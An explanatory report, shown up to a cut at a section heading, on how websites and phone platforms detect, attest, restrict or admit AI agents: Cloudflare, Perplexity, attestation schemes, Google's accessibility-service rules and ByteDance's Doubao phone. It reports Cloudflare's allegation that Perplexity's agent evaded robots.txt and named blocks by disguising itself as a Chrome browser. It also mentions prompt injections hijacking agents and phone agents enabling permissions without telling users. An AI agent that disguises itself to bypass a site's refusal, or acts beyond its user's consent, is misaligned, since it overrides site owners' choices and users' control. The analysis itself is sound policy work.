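Cloudflare's default settings matter because they apply even when a site's owner has never thought about agents. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* recounts that in July 2025 the company announced it would block AI crawlers by default. By early August, more than two and a half million websites were using its tools to refuse AI training altogether. Cloudflare's September 2026 default for new domains also blocked agents on pages with ads.

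Before trying to detect bots, a website can ask them to stay away through its robots.txt file. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how closely different bots followed the file. Under a rule that closes a whole site, for example, a compliant bot should request only robots.txt itself. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied comparatively well, just behind the crawlers that analyze sites for search rankings. However, the study sorted bots by type and operator, so it covered only bots it could identify and would miss an agent that looks like an ordinary browser. This may explain why compliance was lower in the test by Fayolle and colleagues, where one tool of twelve complied.

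Cloudflare accused Perplexity of this kind of disguise on August 4, 2025. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they blocked both of its declared crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, closed them to all bots in robots.txt and blocked the two crawlers by name. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) alleges that when a site blocked the declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to one that posed as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside its published range. Cloudflare estimated that this undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day and the declared ones made 20 to 25 million. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared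 crawler. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Perplexity replied that the analysis was technically flawed and that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity with a third-party service Perplexity used, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. It also argued that Cloudflare couldn't tell malicious scraping from a fetch requested by a user, and so risked blocking legitimate assistants, as Montti reported in Search Engine Journal. Daring Fireball (2025) quotes Perplexity calling the errors "disqualifying", but contrasts Perplexity with ChatGPT, which did the same job and stopped when told to.

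Cloudflare's strongest evidence is its test on new domains. Perplexity's product repeated content from sites that had barred it, and the sites' owners have little reason to care which company ran the fetcher. The daily volumes are less certain, because Cloudflare attributed those requests using machine learning and network signals, and unrelated programs can look alike by those measures. Cloudflare also said that its scoring had flagged as automated all the undeclared traffic it observed, but it could hardly have counted traffic that it mistook for people.

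Perplexity has a better argument on the principle. A person's question prompted each fetch, including those in Cloudflare's test, and a filter that treats such fetches like bulk scraping doesn't account for an important difference. But Perplexity already had a declared name, Perplexity-User, for fetches made on a user's behalf, so a site that blocked that name had considered the request and refused it. If Perplexity did then return under another name, it overrode the site's decision, and better detection would not have settled which of them was entitled to decide.

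### Muse at Walmart

Muse most likely met human-verification checks at Walmart because the bot filter had no way to recognize Meta's partnership with the shop. Muse's cloud machine would have looked suspicious, as would its typing and pointer movements. A shopping agent needs to search, log in and check out, and Song and colleagues note that a site may add a CAPTCHA before any of these steps when traffic resembles a crawler's.

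Walmart's filter would have needed a reliable way to recognize Muse in order to let it through. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself when browsing Amazon's store. If Muse did the same at Walmart, Walmart had no name to put on a list of exceptions, and a scraper could easily have copied a name anyway. Walmart could have allowed Meta's network addresses instead, but that might also have let in other software running there. Agent Gateway avoids the problem because Muse can use Walmart's interface instead of the pages the filter protects.

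### What detection alone can sustain

Detection works best against bulk scraping. A program that copies a million pages gives the site a million chances to notice it, while an agent that books one flight may make only a few dozen requests. A site can also keep out most cloud agents if it updates its detector often and accepts some false alarms. It can occasionally interrupt an assistant running in a customer's own browser, but to stop most of that assistant's tasks, it would probably have to challenge a great many customers. Sites that rely on detection alone are therefore likely to tolerate such assistants, even if their terms of service prohibit them.

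A login can make detection more accurate because the site can wait for more evidence before acting. Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 accounts use agents on every visit, and that the site acts only if the detector from the earlier example flags two visits in a row. If the errors were independent, it would catch 18,050 agent accounts and wrongly accuse 98 people. But a screen reader or a VPN looks just as suspicious on the second visit. If the 3,920 false alarms in the example above came from people whose tools set off the detector every time, waiting for a second visit would clear none of them. If a platform closed accounts on this evidence, most of the people it punished by mistake would be those whose tools repeatedly set off the detector.

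Sites also can't use detection to enforce a policy that depends on whose agent is visiting. Walmart can't use a bot score to admit Muse and refuse an imitation of it, and a bank can't use one to confirm that its customer approved a transfer. An agent's company can sign the agent's requests so that the site can verify who sent them. A platform that wants to exclude agents altogether may instead ask the customer's device to attest to the software it is running.

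## Remote attestation: proving what device and software is asking

Remote attestation is a signed statement, backed by hardware or the operating system, about what device or software is making a request. Unlike a bot score, it gives the service a signature to check. Phone apps have used it for years, because Apple and Google control the operating systems and the signing keys. Websites have had much less access to it, and Google tried and failed to change that in 2023.

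### From challenge to verdict

Suppose a traveler installs an airline's iPhone app that uses App Attest, Apple's attestation service. The app has the phone create a pair of keys in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the processor that never releases the private key. The airline's server sends a single-use random challenge. Apple certifies the key, and the app sends the server a statement that combines Apple's certificate, the public key, the challenge and a code for the app's identity. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists the checks the server should make. The most important are that the certificate must come from Apple, the challenge must be the one the server sent, and the code must match the airline's own app. The server then stores the public key with the customer's account.

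When the traveler books a flight, the server sends a new challenge. The app combines it with the booking request, and the phone signs both with the private key. The server checks the signature against the stored public key and checks that the signature counter has gone up since last time. Someone who recorded the exchange couldn't replay it, because the next challenge would be different. Changing the flight number would invalidate the signature. The airline accepts the booking if everything matches, and otherwise can refuse or ask for more proof.

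On Android, Google assesses the evidence and gives the airline only a verdict. When the phone starts, its hardware records which operating system was loaded and whether the bootloader, the program that loads it, is locked. A key that Google placed in the phone signs this record. Google's Play Integrity service then returns one of several grades. On phones with Android 13 or later, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, "basic" means only that the app is on a physical Android device. "Device" means that the bootloader is locked and the phone runs a system Google has certified. "Strong" also requires security updates from the past year.

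### Who pressed the button

Attestation can show that a genuine phone is running an unmodified copy of the airline's app, but not who decided to book the flight. The signature is just as valid if the "Book" button is tapped by the traveler, an agent, or a scammer who has persuaded the traveler to install remote-control software.

Play Integrity has an optional check that partly fills this gap. It tells an app whether other software on the phone can capture the screen, and whether that software can also operate the app, which Google calls "controlling". The check doesn't identify the software. The app can then show a ready-made message asking the customer to close the risky programs (Google, 2025). A bank has good reason to do this, since remote-control scams can empty an account. But the result is the same for a scammer's tool and an agent the customer chose, so a bank that refuses to continue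 until the customer closes the program blocks both. Google recommends challenging risky traffic before sensitive actions instead of denying access. According to its 2024 documentation, the check also exempts accessibility services that have passed an extra review by Google, which could spare many screen-reader users.

Fraudsters can also use genuine phones. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* warns that high-volume abusers commonly generate valid results on real devices and pass them to bots running elsewhere. An app can make this harder by tying each result to one request and checking how many results the same phone has produced in the past hour. Apple offers a similar count of the keys it has certified for a device, but cautions that App Attest can't definitively identify a phone with a compromised operating system.

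### Tokens that hide which customer is asking

App Attest gives each installed app a lasting key. This suits an airline whose customers have signed in, but it would let a website track people who are only browsing. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a system that avoids this by dividing the work among several parties. The website sends the browser a challenge that names an issuer it trusts. The browser then proves to an attester, for example, that it runs on a valid device or that its user has solved a CAPTCHA. The issuer signs a token, which the browser passes to the website, and the website accepts it only once.

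The issuer signs the token without seeing it. One version does this with RSA, a common signature method. In an example with small numbers, the public modulus is 33, so every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising the signature to the power of 3.

1. The browser wants a signature on 5. It picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40, or 7 after division by 33.
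2. The issuer sees only the 7. It signs it and returns 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. The browser divides 28 by its random number and gets 14.
4. The website checks that 14³ leaves 5, as it should for a valid signature.

The issuer handled 7 and 28, and the website sees 5 and 14, so they can't match the pairs by comparing records. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long. The customer's network address or the timing of the requests could still identify the customer, so Davidson and colleagues discuss hiding addresses and leaving time between the steps.

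Apple's Private Access Tokens apply this design to websites, with Apple as the attester. Apple vouches for the device without identifying it to the website. The token does little to stop an assistant in the customer's own browser, because the device is just as valid when software is clicking. A browser on an agent company's server would have more trouble getting a token. Davidson and colleagues list this use of tokens as a "low-quality" signal against fraud.

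| System | Where it works | What the service learns | Effect on a customer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity | Android apps | The state of the app and phone, and optionally whether other software can control the app | Can stop an agent on the phone if the app uses the optional check |
| App Attest | Apps on Apple devices | That a genuine copy of the app signed the request | Little, if the agent operates the genuine app |
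| Private Access Tokens | Websites, on Apple devices | That Apple vouched for some device | Little in the user's own browser; more on a remote server |
| Google's QR-code check | Websites, with a phone | That someone completed the check on a compatible phone | Interrupts the agent until its user scans the code |

### Web Environment Integrity

In May 2023 the Google engineer Ben Wiser and colleagues proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would bring attestation to the browser. 9to5Google's *Chrome not proceeding with Web Integrity API* explains that a site could request a token attesting key facts about the browser and device. A third party trusted by the site would supply those facts. Google argued that websites often need to know whether a human is present and whether the browser identifies itself accurately.

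Critics saw it as copy protection for the web. One warned in an early reply on Chrome's developer mailing list that site owners would gain the power to dictate how people browse. In *Intent to Prototype* (2023), Wiser shared the concern and pointed to the proposal's stated goal of letting people keep browsing without attestation. The protest grew that summer. EFF's *WEI?* predicted that some sites would turn away anyone without an approved operating system and browser, and that new browsers would find it harder to get started. Vivaldi, which makes a rival browser, called the idea dangerous in *What’s happening with Google’s new “dangerous” Web-Environment-Integrity specification*. Some press reports listed the web's standards body among the opponents, but Moon (2023) replied on its architecture group's mailing list that the group had done nothing official about the proposal.

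As a safeguard, Google's engineers had suggested that the browser withhold the token perhaps 5% or 10% of the time, even on an approved device, so that a site that refused everyone without a token would lose many ordinary visitors. But if the browser made a new decision for each request, a site could ask again, and at 10% only one approved visitor in 1,000 would lack a token three times in a row. If the browser stuck to its decision, the site would have to admit the 10% without tokens, and any bot could pretend to be one of them. Any attestation scheme that admits people without approved devices has this same problem.

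Google abandoned its Web Environment Integrity proposal in November 2023. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes The Register as saying that Apple had already shipped Private Access Tokens, which raised some of the same concerns but were arguably less worrying because far fewer people use Safari than Chrome. A site can reject unapproved browsers without losing much of its traffic only when most of its visitors use approved ones. Chrome's market share is large enough that Google could have put many sites in that position.

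### Google's QR-code check

On April 22, 2026, Google launched Fraud Defense, a successor to its reCAPTCHA service. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a new challenge in which visitors who seem suspicious must scan a QR code with a phone. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, Google software that comes with most Android phones, while an iPhone needs iOS 15 or later. Google had been preparing the check since at least October 2025, when an archived help page listed nearly the same requirement (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

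People who have removed Google's software from their phones fail the check by default, according to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026). In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the check revives Web Environment Integrity by another route. He says the phone's protected hardware produces a description of the device that its owner can't edit, which lets services refuse anyone who runs a modified Android. In the same EFF essay, he recalls that browsers were called "user agents" because they worked for the user, and that people got rid of pop-up ads by installing blockers that websites would never have approved.

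The comparison is fair as a warning, but the check doesn't yet lock anyone out. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* still listed it as a preview on July 24, and Google's help page offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google is also testing a check that asks people to wave or make other gestures at a webcam, with puzzles again as the fallback. That fallback may not last, because AI models can now solve many visual puzzles and a bot can choose the puzzle instead of the QR code. Google will have to accept that weakness or eventually remove the option that protects people with unapproved phones.

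A personal agent can pass the QR check by asking its user to scan the code, much as it would with a CAPTCHA. A bulk scraper would need many scans, but it could automate them with a rack of real phones. A $100 phone that scanned a code every 30 seconds would complete a million scans in under a year, at about a hundredth of a cent each. If Google limited each phone to 20 scans a day, a million scans in a year would take 137 phones and cost about 1.4 cents each. Few personal agents would reach that limit. A check like this can therefore make scraping more expensive while only inconveniencing personal agents, if it limits how often each phone can be used to pass it.

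### Alternative operating systems

People whose software isn't on the approved list can lose features of the apps they use. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) recounts that users of GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy and security, reported in 2026 that they could no longer control their cars through Volkswagen's app. Users of the Android app for the European Union's digital identity wallet made a similar complaint in 2025. GrapheneOS users also can't make contactless payments with Google Wallet.

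The developers of GrapheneOS call Google's security check "phony", and they have a point. Keverenge (2026) notes in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that phones with Android 12 or older can get even the "strong" verdict without recent security updates. An old phone with known weaknesses may pass where an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone fails. Google can reasonably reply that it can't vouch for a system it hasn't tested, and that certified devices have passed hundreds of compatibility tests. But those tests show whether Google has approved the software, which is only loosely related to whether the phone is secure today.

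Apps could use attestation without relying on Google's list. Android lets any developer check the hardware's signed record directly and decide which operating systems to accept. The German interior ministry's technical guidelines for the country's digital identity wallet call for the "strong" verdict on newer phones but note that direct checking could support systems without Google Play. Direct checking is more work for developers, who have to maintain their own list of accepted systems.

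### Using attestation to exclude or admit agents

To shut agents out of its website, an airline would need a signed statement that the customer was using an approved browser with automation switched off. No widely used browser offers websites such a statement. To provide one, a browser maker would first have to define automation, which is awkward now that browsers come with their own assistants. Google, for example, would have to decide whether Gemini in Chrome counted. A rule against all software that can operate the page might also block screen readers.

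Attestation could also help an airline admit agents. An agent's app could prove to its maker that it was an unmodified copy, and the maker could then sign a token for the airline, which would then know whose agent was visiting. Fraud Defense already lets sites allow or block agents by identity, but it relies on signatures from the agent's company and Google's own detection. Google doesn't say whether it also attests the customer's device.

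Privacy Pass could hide the customer's identity in such an arrangement, but then the airline couldn't tell whether an agent had caused trouble before. This matters little for booking, since the customer has to log in anyway. For fare searches, a site might want a way to withdraw trust from a visitor without learning who the visitor is. *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (Meunier, 2026), a draft from Cloudflare, might make this possible by letting a site send back a state update when it accepts a token.

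A prompt injection can hijack a genuine agent without changing its code, so the agent's attestation remains valid. The airline would receive a correctly signed request to do something the traveler never wanted. It would at least know from the attestation which company's agent was responsible, but it would still need the traveler to confirm large payments.

### How far a lock-out could go

Most Android apps don't use Google's attestation. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, searched 125,421 apps collected in April 2025 for traces of Play Integrity or SafetyNet, the service it replaced. About 90% contained neither. Only 321 of 12,847 banking apps, or 2.5%, referred to Play Integrity, compared with 9.3% of apps with at least a million downloads. Many more banking apps still referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had already shut down. The banking figure includes obscure apps with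 "bank" in their technical name, and some banks check phones by other means. Even so, attestation is unlikely to suddenly shut agents out of most apps.

The security benefits of attestation could still persuade more platforms to adopt it. It helps a service reject altered copies of its app and phones simulated on a server, which attackers can use to target many accounts at once. A bank would therefore have reason to use it even if no customer had an agent. According to MacDonald and Herwig, Google has suggested that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorized use, though developers who adopt these features may also have better defenses in general.

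A shop that wants to use attestation mainly to block agents has to consider the customers it would lose. In the earlier example, an order placed by hand earns a shop $8 and an agent's order earns $4.50. Suppose there are 20 agent orders for every 1,000 placed by hand, and every blocked user goes back to shopping by hand. Blocking the agents then gains the shop $70, which is less than it earns from nine ordinary orders. If even 0.9% of its other customers can't pass the check or give up on it, the shop ends up earning less. If there were 200 agent orders per 1,000, the shop could lose almost 9% of its other customers before it was worse off. Attestation therefore becomes more attractive to such a shop as agents become more popular.

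The shop can turn away fewer people by checking only suspicious visitors. In the earlier example of a million visits, the detector flagged 9,800 of the 980,000 human visits. If 5% of people couldn't pass, checking everyone would turn away 49,000 human visits, while checking only the flagged ones would turn away 490. However, any agents the detector missed would get through unchecked. The shop could also accept phones that meet only the lower "device" grade. Google estimated that requiring a recent security update would cut "strong" results by about 14.5%, while its stricter rules for the "device" grade would affect only about 0.4%.

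Relying on Apple and Google creates another risk. Davidson and colleagues explain that if attackers break one attester's procedure, a website can't tell which of an issuer's tokens came from that attester and may have to distrust them all. A bank that required attestation would then have to choose between admitting forged devices and turning away customers. Platforms that keep another means of access would cope better, but agents could use it too.

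Antitrust law may also discourage a complete lock-out. Google says that Play Integrity blocks nobody, because each developer decides what to do with the verdict. That argument is weaker for Google Wallet, where Google is also the developer. It would be weaker still if Google's attestation shut out agents that compete with Gemini. GrapheneOS says that keeping its users out of banking and government apps breaks EU law, and has suggested legal action against contractors that do so.

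Banks seem the most likely to accept these drawbacks. Many of their customers already use a phone app, and a bank can lose more from one emptied account than it earns from many customers. A bank could require attestation for transfers in its app and still let people check their balance in any browser. An agent on the phone would then face the strictest checks when it tried to move money.

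## Phone permissions and the limits on agents that operate apps

Phones normally keep apps apart, so a game can't read a banking app and an agent can't operate an airline's app. Android makes one large exception for accessibility services, which let one app read and operate others to help people with disabilities. Agents could use these services too, but Google now forbids most of them from doing so. An agent company can instead seek deeper access from a phone maker, as ByteDance did in China.

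### How one app operates another

Suppose a traveler installs an agent that works as an accessibility service. Only the traveler can start the service, by switching it on in the phone's settings, according to Google's developer page *AccessibilityService*. Android then notifies the agent when something changes on the screen, such as the airline's app opening. The agent requests the window's contents and receives them as a tree. The window might contain a form with a date field and a "Book" button inside it, each listed with its text and position. The agent chooses the button and has Android tap it. The screen changes, Android sends another notification, and the agent reads the new tree.

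The service can also take screenshots, press the Back and Home buttons, and draw on top of other apps. A screenshot fails if the window holds content marked as secure. The tree can be out of date, so an agent may tap where a button used to be.

Developers found many other uses for these abilities. A password manager has to detect a login screen in another app and fill in two fields. An automation tool may have to press a button in an app that offers no other way to control it. PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services* names the password manager LastPass and the automation tool Tasker among the apps that relied on these services.

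A program that steals from bank accounts, called a banking Trojan, needs the same abilities. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) describes how a Trojan lays a fake login page over the real banking app and records what the victim types. It can then read the bank's one-time code and approve its own transfers. The thief only has to persuade the victim to turn on the same setting that blind people use for screen readers.

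### Google's rules from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Google gave developers 30 days to justify their use of Android's accessibility service or have their apps removed from the Play Store. Developers protested and Google relented, according to Malwarebytes. From November 3, 2021, developers of apps written for Android 12 had to declare any use of the service and get Google's approval. In 2022 Google barred Play Store apps from using the service to record phone calls. Android 13, released the same year, required users to lift a restriction in an app's own settings before turning on accessibility access for an app from outside an app store.

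The latest policy is aimed at agents. Since January 28, 2026, Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* has barred Play Store apps from using the API to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Apps may still use it to follow fixed rules that a person has written, and verified accessibility tools may act autonomously if this serves their main purpose of helping people with disabilities. Google's *Preview* presents the change as a clarification of existing rules. It gives three reasons: autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge or consent.

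Three imaginary travel apps show where the policy draws the line.

| App | Play Store policy | With Advanced Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tool that opens a boarding pass whenever the phone reaches the airport | Allowed, with disclosure, the user's consent and Google's approval | Blocked |
| General agent that finds and books a cheap flight on request | Forbidden | Blocked |
| Voice-controlled agent built for people who can't use a touchscreen | Allowed if Google accepts it as an accessibility tool | Allowed |

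The maker of the second app might object that the traveler initiates the booking by asking for it, so the agent only plans and executes. The wording leaves some room for this argument, but Google also requires every automated action to serve "a narrow and clearly understood purpose", which a general agent would struggle to meet because its purpose changes with each request. The maker could instead have an AI model write a script once, ask the traveler to approve it, and replay it for each trip. But Google might not accept that a person had defined the script, and the script would fail whenever the airline moved a button.

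The third app would lose its exemption if its maker sold it to everyone. Google says a voice-activated assistant for the general public doesn't qualify, even if it helps some people with motor impairments. Password managers don't qualify as accessibility tools either, but they can use the facility under the ordinary rules because filling in a saved password takes no planning.

The policy covers only apps that developers distribute through Google's store. A determined traveler could install a general agent from elsewhere and turn off the Android 13 restriction. Few people are likely to do this, and anyone who does gives up Google's review of the app.

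### Advanced Protection Mode

Advanced Protection is a single setting that turns on Android's strongest defenses. Google introduced it with Android 16 for people who want extra security, and extended it to accessibility services in Android 17. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) says the mode now removes access to those services from all apps not labeled as accessibility tools. It also blocks apps from unknown sources, according to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, so users can't bypass the store.

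Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* describes a March 2026 test of Advanced Protection with dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating notifications. On a Pixel 9a running the Android 17 beta, the reporter couldn't give the app accessibility access until they turned Advanced Protection off. An app that already had access would have lost it. On an Android 16 phone, dynamicSpot still worked with the mode on.

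Unlike the store policy, this restriction is technical, so it also stops apps whose developers ignore the policy. It affects only people who turn the mode on, and they can turn it off. However, Google plans to let organizations turn the mode on for phones they manage, so an employee could lose an agent because of a decision their employer made for other reasons.

### The Doubao phone

Google's store policy has little direct effect in China, which blocks Google's services. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, worked with the phone maker ZTE there to build its Doubao assistant into the operating system of the Nubia M153. The phone, a prototype for developers and industry professionals, went on sale on December 1, 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495) and sold out. In the official demonstration, the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants, according to Caixin's *ByteDance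 Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025).

ZTE had given the assistant a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software send taps and other input to any app. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that phone makers normally reserve this permission for their own system components. Users can't grant it to a downloaded app in the settings. The permission also let the assistant work in the background, whereas ordinary accessibility tools have to keep the app they are operating on the screen.

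Several of China's largest apps reacted within days. On December 3, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out with a message about an abnormal "login environment" after the assistant tried to run it. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers in their apps to disable the assistant before continuing. Restrictions spread to Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings.

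WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls. ByteDance's Doubao team replied to critics that the permission involved no hacking and that users had to authorize the assistant before it operated the phone. The team also said the assistant would not make payments, verify a user's identity, or store screen content in the cloud for training.

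WeChat's explanation is plausible, because software that looks for automation would have found it on this phone even if no one at Tencent had heard of the device. ByteDance promised not to store screen content for training, but that promise covered less than many users probably assumed. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a widely shared video in which a user's bank balance appeared on other devices signed in to Doubao. Private information could leave the phone without ByteDance breaking its promise.

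ByteDance quickly switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, then restricted the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity. These concessions reduced the conflict, but neither side had a general rule for which apps an agent could use.

ByteDance proposed one on September 14, 2026, when it launched a consumer version of the assistant. Its Screen Automation Execution Protocol, or SAEP, lets developers declare whether the assistant may operate their apps. They can do this for a whole app or only for certain pages and actions, so a shopping app could permit searches and forbid purchases. For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate other companies' apps only with their consent. After that, it would gradually start operating any app that had not refused, depending on the app's level of risk.

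By the end of the 30 days, 155 apps had refused. 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) ("The first AI phone, 'rejected' by half the internet") counts 66 from Tencent, 23 from Alibaba, 14 from the video company Kuaishou and 11 from the delivery company Meituan. These four companies account for 114 of the refusals, or 74%. Banks and all three national phone operators also refused. Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) notes that a slightly earlier version of the list gave no reasons for the refusals.

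The apps probably have different reasons for refusing. Lv (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* ("151 apps refuse to work with the Doubao phone assistant"), points to private messages on social apps, disputed payments on shopping apps, identity checks at banks and cheating in games. These concerns don't easily explain why the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi refused, but both compete with Doubao, and Lv suggests that they want to keep control of how users reach them. The four large companies' refusals also cover so many different apps that they look more like company policy than a judgment about each app's risks.

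A refusal under SAEP doesn't stop customers from using an app by hand, but some owners of the new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, may have lost access to a game they were playing themselves because the phone had an assistant on it. On September 24, they reported that Tencent's Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. The Doubao team said the assistant had not operated Tencent's games. Tencent's game rules forbid unauthorized outside software, and its security checks may have reacted to the assistant's presence, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

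Like robots.txt, SAEP depends on the agent's maker to comply, but it has a better chance of working because one company runs the assistant and has publicly promised to respect refusals. The apps that refused have blocked the assistant without needing to detect it. Apps that stay silent will tolerate it, at least until they notice it. The refusals make the assistant much less useful because many errands need several apps. To arrange dinner, it might read a friend's message in WeChat, find a table on Meituan and pay with Alipay, and all three have refused. Even if half of all apps allowed the assistant, each deciding independently, it could complete only one in eight errands that needed three apps.

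### What phone makers give their own assistants

Four weeks after Google's policy on autonomous apps took effect, Google announced that its own assistant, Gemini, would operate apps. In a preview on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, Gemini could order food or groceries and book rides in selected apps in the United States and Korea. McCullough (2026) explains in *The Intelligent OS* that developers don't have to change their apps. Users can watch Gemini work and take over at any point, and Gemini alerts them before a purchase. Google extended the feature in May as part of Gemini Intelligence, and Google's *Building for the intelligence system on Android* describes the first apps as belonging to "partners". Beebom reports that Gemini works only in apps the user allows.

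Google also offers a more orderly method called AppFunctions. A developer describes an action the app can perform, such as "createNote", and an assistant calls it directly instead of tapping through the screen. An airline could offer one for changing seats. Android 16 and later support this, but only "trusted, system-privileged applications" can call the functions, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*. A comment in Android's source code, from Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission*, likewise says that only privileged system apps currently receive the necessary permission. An agent that a traveler downloads therefore can't call these functions, even though any app can offer them.

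From Android 17, an app can't identify which assistant is calling it, because Android leaves that field blank. This stops an airline from serving Gemini while refusing a Samsung assistant, which helps competition among the assistants that phone makers have allowed. But the airline also can't tell from the call whose assistant booked the wrong flight, as it could with an ordinary web API.

Apple's App Intents work similarly on iPhones. Developers use them to offer actions to Siri and to Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. Apple doesn't offer outside developers an equivalent of Android's accessibility service, so an agent from its App Store can't read the airline's app and tap its buttons.

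| Facility | Who can use it | What it can operate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's screen automation | Google's assistant | Apps that Google selects and the user allows |
| AppFunctions | Assistants with system privileges | Functions that an app's developer offers |
| INJECT_EVENTS | Software that the phone maker builds in or approves | In principle, any app |
| Accessibility service | Apps the user allows, but not general agents from the Play Store | In principle, any app |
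| App Intents | Siri, Shortcuts and other Apple features | Actions that an app's developer offers |

An outside agent can still get onto a phone through a deal with its maker. Samsung is working with Perplexity on similar automation for its assistant Bixby, according to heise online's *Gemini for Android becomes agentic*. Such deals are hard to get. ByteDance approached several phone makers, but most refused to give Doubao the access it needed, partly because they were building their own assistants. They had a large user base to protect. Assistants from China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users in September 2025, compared with 287 million for standalone AI apps, according to QuestMobile figures reported by Caixin.

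### Malware or self-preference

Google has a real security problem. A Trojan and a helpful agent need the same access, and a scammer on the phone can talk a frightened customer into granting it to either. A prompt injection in one app could also hijack an agent and send it into others. Google was restricting accessibility services in 2017, long before it had its own agent to protect.

These points support the Advanced Protection restriction better than they support the store policy. A Trojan's developer won't tell Google's reviewers that the app plans its own actions, and Google had already banned deceptive apps, so the policy mainly restricts developers who comply with it. It may still improve security indirectly, because if popular agents all asked for accessibility access, people would get used to granting it and be less suspicious of a Trojan's request.

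The main evidence that Google is favoring its own agent is what it allows Gemini to do. Gemini also plans and carries out actions in other companies' apps, and Google manages the risk with permission for each app, a live view and alerts before purchases. Google could require the same safeguards of outside agents, which suggests that security isn't its only motive, as with Amazon's block on Muse.

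Google could reply that it controls Gemini and can fix it quickly, whereas an outside agent may depend on an AI model whose maker can change it after Google's review. This is a good reason to supervise outside agents more closely, but a phone maker's approval doesn't guarantee safety. Sacks cites a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents. It found that the agents turned on accessibility permissions and could read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords, without notifying users. Some left the permission on after hailing a ride.

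ByteDance has favored its own services too. A National Business Daily reporter found in *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) ("The second Doubao phone arrives") that, on the day the NaviX Ultra went on sale, its assistant couldn't operate WeChat, Meituan or Taobao but could call on ByteDance's own products first. SAEP's waiting period explains why the other companies' apps were closed to it. Even so, a customer who asks such an assistant to buy something may end up in a shop run by the company that makes the assistant.

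McCullough says Google's automation framework is for "AI agents and assistants" and that Google wants to bring it to more developers and phone makers. If Google lets a downloaded agent apply for this access on the same conditions as Gemini, the charge that Google favors its own agent will be much weaker. If Google reserves the framework for system apps, outside agents on Android will have to rely on websites, official APIs or access granted by a phone maker.

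### Agents for disabled users

Disabled people, for whom Google made accessibility services, may have the most to gain from agents. Someone with a tremor may find it exhausting to hit a dozen small buttons in an airline's app, and an agent could reduce the task to one spoken request. Google's exemption permits this, and covers tools for cognitive disabilities as well as for impaired sight or movement. But a developer can't use the exemption and also sell the same agent to the general public, so agents for disabled people will probably have smaller budgets than general ones and improve more slowly.

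The exemption also gives makers of general agents a reason to present them as accessibility tools. If many did, Google would probably demand more proof from every applicant, including small developers of genuine tools. Some app developers might also block accessibility tools along with agents. Play Integrity does not flag verified accessibility services, but a developer's own check for software that controls the app might. A bank trying to keep out agents could then stop blind customers from using its app.

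Google could avoid part of this problem by considering the user's needs as well as the app's purpose. For example, it could let people who already rely on a screen reader or a switch device give the same access to a general agent that Google has reviewed. Scammers would try to coach victims into claiming the exception, so Google might have to delay access for a day or require confirmation from a trusted contact. Either step would inconvenience these users, but less than having no capable agent would.

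## Anti-hacking law from early scraping cases to Amazon v. Perplexity

A platform that can't keep an agent out by technical means can ask a court to block it. In the United States, platforms have relied most on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 against people who break into computers. The law forbids access "without authorization" but doesn't define the phrase. This makes it hard to apply when a customer sends an agent into their own account, because the customer permits the visit but the platform may forbid it. Courts have disagreed for more than two decades about whose permission counts. In August 2026, a federal appeals court let Perplexity's agent keep shopping on Amazon, but it based its decision on who was visiting Amazon rather than on whose permission the visitor needed.

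### What a platform has to prove

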